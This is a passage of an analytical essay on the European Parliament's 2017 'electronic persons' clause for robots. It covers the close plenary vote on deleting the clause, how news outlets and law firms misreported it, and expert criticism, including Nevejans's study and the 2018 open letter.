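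Therese Comodini Cachia, a Maltese member, was the EPP's shadow rapporteur for the report, which means she negotiated the text for a group other than the rapporteur's. In the debate she said the report discussed different solutions and was "prescriptive only on one element: robots are not human", however autonomous they became.

Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian S&D member, gave the clearest statement of the liability reading in his explanation of vote. He said electronic personality was a possibility for the Commission to assess, to make it easier to compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". He combined two of the options by treating the status as part of the compulsory insurance scheme. But his version fills the gap in liability without releasing humans from responsibility, which answers Lebreton and Petir better than anything Delvaux said in the debate.

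Sergio Cofferati, an Italian S&D member, sounded more like a critic, although he voted to keep the clause. He said that law and ethics concern people, not machines, so ethical responsibility should fall on the machines' creators.

### The vote on deleting the clause

Two identical amendments proposed deleting paragraph 59(f), the electronic persons clause. One came from a cross-party list of more than 38 members and the other from the Eurosceptic group EFDD. The minutes list the vote on them as "8s=13s", where "s" stands for deletion. The plenary rejected them by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so the clause would have been removed if fifteen members had switched sides.

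The name lists in the minutes give this split by group.

| Group | Delete | Keep | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 65 | 103 | 13 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 24 | 140 | 0 |
| ECR (conservative) | 52 | 2 | 3 |
| ALDE (liberal) | 51 | 10 | 2 |
| GUE/NGL (left) | 3 | 38 | 2 |
| Greens/EFA | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| EFDD (Eurosceptic) | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| ENF (far right) | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| Non-attached | 10 | 1 | 0 |

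Twelve members later asked for the minutes to show that they had meant to vote differently. One was Gericke, who was recorded as voting to keep the clause he had just denounced. These corrections would make the count 311 to 286, without changing the result.

In an unusual alignment, Greens, liberals, conservatives and the far right mostly voted to delete the clause, while the centre-left and the left mostly voted to keep it. Most EFDD members who took part voted against their own group's amendment. The two largest groups split partly by nationality. Parltrack's breakdown shows the EPP's Polish members voting 20 to 1 to keep the clause and its Czech members voting 7 to 0 to delete it, and 17 of the 24 S&D members who voted to delete it were Italian.

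Three other amendments from the same sponsors, against passages on human enhancement and on employment, received between 112 and 125 votes, so each lacked the support of more than half of the 285 members who wanted to delete the clause. Opposition to the clause therefore went well beyond the members who shared Škripek's fears about transhumanism. More members also opposed the clause than opposed the part of recital AC that raises the possibility of a new legal category for robots, which survived by 433 votes to 170.

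Regner's jibe about not having read the report cannot explain the split vote either. Six members had written opinions on the report for other committees and must have known it well. Kallas, Charanzová and Cristian-Silviu Buşoi voted to delete the clause, while Michał Boni, Ádám Kósa and Georg Mayer voted to keep it.

Delvaux's explanations are strong evidence of why she proposed the status, and Comodini Cachia and Mamikins understood the text in much the same way. Her explanations are weaker evidence of what the whole Parliament meant, because the committee had rewritten her clause and the plenary voted on the text, not her speeches. A vote to keep the clause could mean support for electronic persons or, as it probably did for Cofferati, only willingness to let the Commission study them. Members gave many different reasons for deleting the clause, so the 285 votes for deletion do not show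 that 285 members read it as a grant of rights to robots.

The minutes also confirm Agence Europe's count of 396 votes in favour of the resolution as a whole. The higher figure in Parliament's legislative database comes from a separate vote on the reference to strict liability in recital AD.

Delvaux's statement after the vote, in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, does not mention electronic persons. She was pleased that the plenary had adopted her report, but disappointed that a "right-wing coalition" of ALDE, the EPP and the ECR had refused to consider possible job losses. The plenary had just voted 328 to 286 to reject her call for a debate on new employment models and a basic income, and that seems to have mattered more to her than keeping the clause.

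## How newspapers and outside experts reported the clause

Most journalists who covered the clause also discussed liability. Their mistakes were mainly about how much Parliament had decided and which version of the text it had approved. The best-known academic critic had read the draft closely and understood electronic personhood as a way of making robots liable, but still opposed it.

### The draft, June 2016

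Reuters reported on Delvaux's draft three weeks after its date, and Fortune republished the story as *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as 'Electronic Persons' in Europe* (2016). The reporters correctly called the text a draft motion, expected it to struggle to win support in Parliament, and explained that it would not be binding even if it passed. They also mentioned the register and the funds to cover robots' liabilities. But they ended their quotation of the clause at "specific rights and obligations". Readers therefore learned that robots might get rights, but not that the only obligation Delvaux had named, in the words that came next, was to make good any damage.

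Within a week, the trade publication Industrial Updates reported that the EU was considering "giving robots human rights", "according to Reuters". The London law firm Bristows put the article, *Robots will become 'electronic persons' under European Union plan* (2016), on its own site. The Reuters story in Fortune does not mention human rights. The trade article also attributed a German engineering association's criticism to Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, but Reuters had named them only as companies the association represents. Careless paraphrasing is therefore the most likely source of the "human rights" phrase.

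Some early expert reactions were about the name. In IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought the word "person" in the draft would probably cause trouble. The philosopher Arto Laitinen, writing in 2016 for ROSE, a Finnish research project on robots, called the motion "nuanced" and agreed that the law on liability needed updating. But he argued that insurance, compensation funds and registration numbers would work without electronic persons. He found talk of robots' rights and responsibilities misleading because robots feel nothing and have no stake in their own survival, and he suggested the term "e-servants" instead.

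### The committee vote, January 2017

Parliament's press office described the clause accurately on the day the committee voted. Its press release, *Robots* (European Parliament, 2017), presents electronic-person status as a long-term possibility that "should also be considered" to clarify who is responsible for damage. The release does not mention rights for robots.

The committee had changed the clause's wording but had not yet published the result, which made the clause hard for journalists to quote accurately. *New rules for robots backed by European Parliament committee*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, Out-Law, warned readers that the new wording was not yet available. The committee's report is dated 27 January, 15 days after the vote. In the meantime, Delvaux's draft was the obvious text to quote.

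The committee deleted "specific rights" from the clause and added "in the long run", but two outlets quoted the earlier wording as the text it had approved. The Irish news site The Journal ran a story from the news agency AFP, *Robots should be given legal status as 'electronic persons'*, and added a passage saying the report would give robots "specific rights and obligations". The American Bar Association's magazine, ABA Journal, quoted the same phrase in *Should robots be civilly liable for damage they cause?*, from a report it described as "endorsed last week".

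AFP's own story, *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), does not mention electronic persons. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* does not use the phrase about rights, but it quotes another passage the committee had replaced, about how a machine can be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts.

| Report | What the committee had done, according to the report | How it covered liability | Text it quoted on robots' status |
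|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | Passed a resolution that "could force" the Commission to start work on laws | Insurance, a fund and driverless cars | None |
| The Journal | Recommended creating the status | AFP's passages, plus the duty to make good damage | The draft, as if approved |
| The Independent | Voted to propose granting the status | In the subheading and the first sentence | The draft, which it called a draft |
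| ABA Journal | Endorsed a report that raised the idea | In the headline | The draft, as if approved |
| Out-Law | Called for new laws on liability | In the first sentence | The draft, with a warning |

The ABA Journal quoted an old draft, but it did not mistake the request for a study for a decision, since it also told readers that the EU "may consider the idea". The Independent labelled its source as a draft but exaggerated the vote. Members had voted to ask the Commission to examine the status among other options, and the coming plenary vote could not give robots any legal status. AFP's "could force" was also wrong, because the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons.

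A third mistake, confusing legal personality with human standing, was less common in these news reports than the coverage's reputation suggests. The Daily Mail came closest in tone, with three pictures of the Terminator and a headline that mentioned a "Terminator-style rise of the machines". But the headline was about preventing a robot uprising, which has little to do with robots' rights.

Other headlines referred to legal rights, such as New Atlas' *EU to debate robot legal rights, mandatory "kill switches"*. Law firms also used the term. The day after the vote, Osborne Clarke told clients in *European Parliament considers introducing legal rights and responsibilities for robots* (2017) that the proposal "could pave the way" for both. The firm's headline was close to the draft's "specific rights and obligations", and companies have legal rights too, so it was out of date but not unreasonable.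 Neither version of the clause gave a similar basis for "human rights".

Some writers explained well that legal status does not imply human rights. Oman Observer's *EU's move to give robots legal status* (2017), datelined London, compared robots with corporations, which carry legal responsibility without having human rights. *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a 'person'?*, an essay the World Economic Forum published in February, opened with the question of whether a self-aware robot should have the same rights as humans. It then moved on to liability and suggested that robots might, like corporations, earn money, pay taxes, own assets and be sued. The essay relied on the 2016 draft, although the committee's text was available by then, and gave readers the impression that the committee was debating equal rights.

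### The plenary vote, February 2017

Parliament's press officers left the words "electronic persons" out of their release on the plenary vote, which EU Reporter republished. They wrote that members wanted the Commission to look into a possible long-term status "to establish who is liable" for damage. DW's *Ethical standards for robotics* (2017), which the German broadcaster credited to AFP and Parliament, used almost the same sentence.

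Reuters gave the clause little space. Its story, *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (Prodhan, 2017), mentions liability for the actions of robots in its opening sentence, which Kirkpatrick (2017) reproduced in *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax*. Most of the rest of the story is about the rejected tax and the robotics industry's relief. Neither Reuters nor DW reported the close vote on deleting the clause.

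The official summary described the first half of the clause fairly, except that it said the new status would help to "establish" who pays. A status that made the robot itself liable would settle that question. The press officers also left out the second half, about robots that deal with third parties, in both January and February. Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* quoted the adopted clause in full.

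The law firm CMS accepted the liability reading but still discussed robots' rights, in the sense in which a company has rights. Its analysis was headlined *Do robots have rights?*, but the lawyers explained that the idea "is actually based on very practical considerations". They wrote that suing a robot would be worthwhile only if insurance covered the damage. They added that a robot with legal personality could become a party to a contract, with rights and obligations under it. They also asked whether robots should be paid for their work, as in Delvaux's draft, so that they could build up assets, pay their own premiums and be taxed.

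### The study Parliament commissioned

The Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, who finished it in October 2016. In the study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) welcomed the attempt to write liability rules for autonomous robots but called legal personality for them "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

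She concluded that the proposed status would meet "a simple operational objective", which was to make robots liable. Campaigners for animal legal personality argue that some animals are conscious and can suffer, she noted, whereas Delvaux's draft did not tie the status to consciousness. Her account is strong evidence for the liability reading because she was an opponent, writing when the clause still contained the word "rights".

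Her main argument started from the fact that a company can act in law only because humans represent it. If a human also represented the electronic person, she argued, the status would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If no human did, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to act in law by itself, which she thought impossible and likely to remain so for a long time. She believed the draft leaned towards the second option because it applied the status to robots that make their own decisions and described machines as "responsible" for their acts.

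The second half of the dilemma is convincing. The first is weaker, because a legal fiction such as a company can be useful even with humans behind it. Nevejans needed a further argument that this particular fiction would achieve nothing, and she argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

She also warned that legal personality would "unavoidably" bring unwanted rights. She asked whether a robot would have a right to life, dignity or retirement, and whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary before looking after an elderly patient. Nobody would buy such machines, she argued. But companies have legal personality without a right to retire, so robots could too. Her example of pay is stronger, because the draft included a provision for payments to robots. She also overstated the recital on robots' legal category,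 taking it to mean that creating legal personality would require respect for robots' rights and duties. Delvaux had only raised the category as a question.

Towards the end, Nevejans accused supporters of legal personality of having "a fanciful vision of the robot, inspired by science-fiction novels and cinema". This may describe some supporters, but she had already shown that it did not describe the draft clause, which had a practical purpose and did not assume consciousness.

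Several of the committee's later edits match her criticisms. She wanted the expression "robots' liability" banned, and the committee reworded a similar phrase. She also objected to the recitals on robots becoming self-aware and on machines being responsible for their acts, and the committee removed both. Her study may have influenced these changes, but others could have made the same objections. The committee still kept the clause, and Out-Law pointed out in February that Parliament had gone against the advice in its own study.

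### The open letter of 2018

In spring 2018 the Commission was preparing its first policy paper on AI. Nevejans feared that it might include legal personality for robots, so she wrote an open letter against the idea and asked colleagues to sign it (Nevejans 2018, *AI and Robotics*). Many other specialists endorsed the letter, but it and the 2016 study are not independent expert verdicts, because Nevejans wrote both.

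In her appeal for signatures, she described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". This is stronger than the resolution's wording, although she quoted the clause correctly below her name. The instruction to study the options is in the opening words of paragraph 59, so when item (f) is quoted alone, "creating a specific legal status for robots" looks like a demand. This may also explain why some journalists mistook the request for a decision.

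The number of signatories kept growing. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 from 14 countries on 11 April 2018. *Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* (Hansens) put the number at 162 two days later. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), by a Utrecht University legal scholar, reported 257 by 8 June.

In a passage quoted by Euronews (2018), the signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had wrongly assumed that humans could not be held liable for self-learning machines. They also rejected three legal models for the status. They did not oppose regulation, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that signed, said the aim was to support an EU legal instrument on robots.

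The natural person model would treat a robot in law like a human being. The signatories objected that robots would then hold human rights, such as rights to remuneration and citizenship, in conflict with European human rights law. Daily Sabah reported this objection under the headline *Giving robots legal status breaches human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). The argument is sound against that model, but neither Delvaux nor the adopted text proposed it.

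The legal entity model is the one used for companies. UP Magazine reported, when the letter had 220 signatories, that they objected that a legal entity needs natural persons to represent and direct it. This objection is half of the dilemma in Nevejans's study. It shows that a robot could not run its own legal affairs, but it does not rule out a legislator appointing a person to run them.

The last model was the trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories thought trusts were too complicated and pointed out that a human trustee would still have to manage the robot's affairs.

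All three objections rest on the assumption that electronic personality would have to copy an existing model. But Parliament had left open a new category, whose rules a legislator could write from scratch. The signatories could fairly reply that Parliament had given no idea what those rules would be, so they had to test the idea against models lawyers knew.

Some of them also suspected a commercial motive. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, told Delcker that Parliament's position was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delcker reported that some manufacturers supported legal personality, but did not name them. But the German engineering association, whose members include robot makers, had opposed the idea in June 2016. Its robotics director, Patrick Schwarzkopf, called it bureaucratic and said it might happen "in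 50 years but not in 10 years".

Defenders repeated the comparison with companies. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that a robot with legal personality would not be self-conscious or able to "marry another robot". Delcker also described an insurance scheme funded partly by wealth that robots would accumulate, which was closer to Delvaux's draft than to the text Parliament had adopted 14 months earlier.

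Delvaux replied to the letter on 13 April. According to Hansens, she complained that the experts had read only part of her report, denied that Parliament had meant to give robots human rights, and repeated that it had asked only for a study. She added that she personally preferred to place liability on whoever could best prevent the risk. She had told Delcker that she was not sure electronic personality was a good idea and had mainly wanted to start a public debate. This was more cautious than her comments to an interviewer in 2016, though by 2018 she was answering criticism from well over a hundred experts.

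Her complaint did not apply to every signatory. The Utrecht scholar quoted the clause accurately on the RENFORCE Blog, noted that Parliament had asked for an analysis, and signed anyway. One reason was the resolution's definition of autonomy. The scholar suggested that under this definition even the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, might be "taking decisions". A colleague at Utrecht, Sybe de Vries, doubted that the EU had the power to create such a status. These objections were to the clause as Parliament wrote it, so correcting the newspapers would not have answered them.

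The Commission published its policy paper on 25 April 2018 without proposing electronic personality.

### Scholars who thought the question worth asking

Other academics used the clause as a starting point for a broader debate. In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection of articles on social robots, Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022) called the question of robots' moral or legal standing "important and timely". Their argument, which had little to do with compensation, was that people respond to social robots as if they were other social beings, so the traditional view of machines as mere tools may no longer be enough. This is a reasonable case for studying the question, and the editors included contributors who disagreed about the answer.

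The Brazilian jurist Sergio Avila Negri saw the European documents as a pragmatic attempt to follow company law, but thought the attempt overlooked important differences between robots and companies. Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo argued that lawmakers should decide on legal personality one application at a time, according to its practical function, without first settling whether machines have minds. Their argument is probably the best academic defence of Parliament's request, though it would also let the Commission conclude that no robot needed the status.

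The editors cited Delvaux's 2016 draft instead of the adopted resolution and described its purpose as "social and legal integration". The stated purpose in both versions was liability, and neither clause mentions social integration. Readers who know the clause only from this editorial could easily mistake it for an early proposal about robots' place in society.

Zevenbergen and several colleagues (2018) were more accurate. They reported that Parliament had asked the Commission to explore liability and had "raised the possibility" of legal personality. However, they called it "AI Personhood", which is broader than the text. The clause is about robots, and Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires a physical body. An AI agent that exists only as software would not meet that definition, however sophisticated, so the clause is a poor precedent for giving such an agent legal personality.
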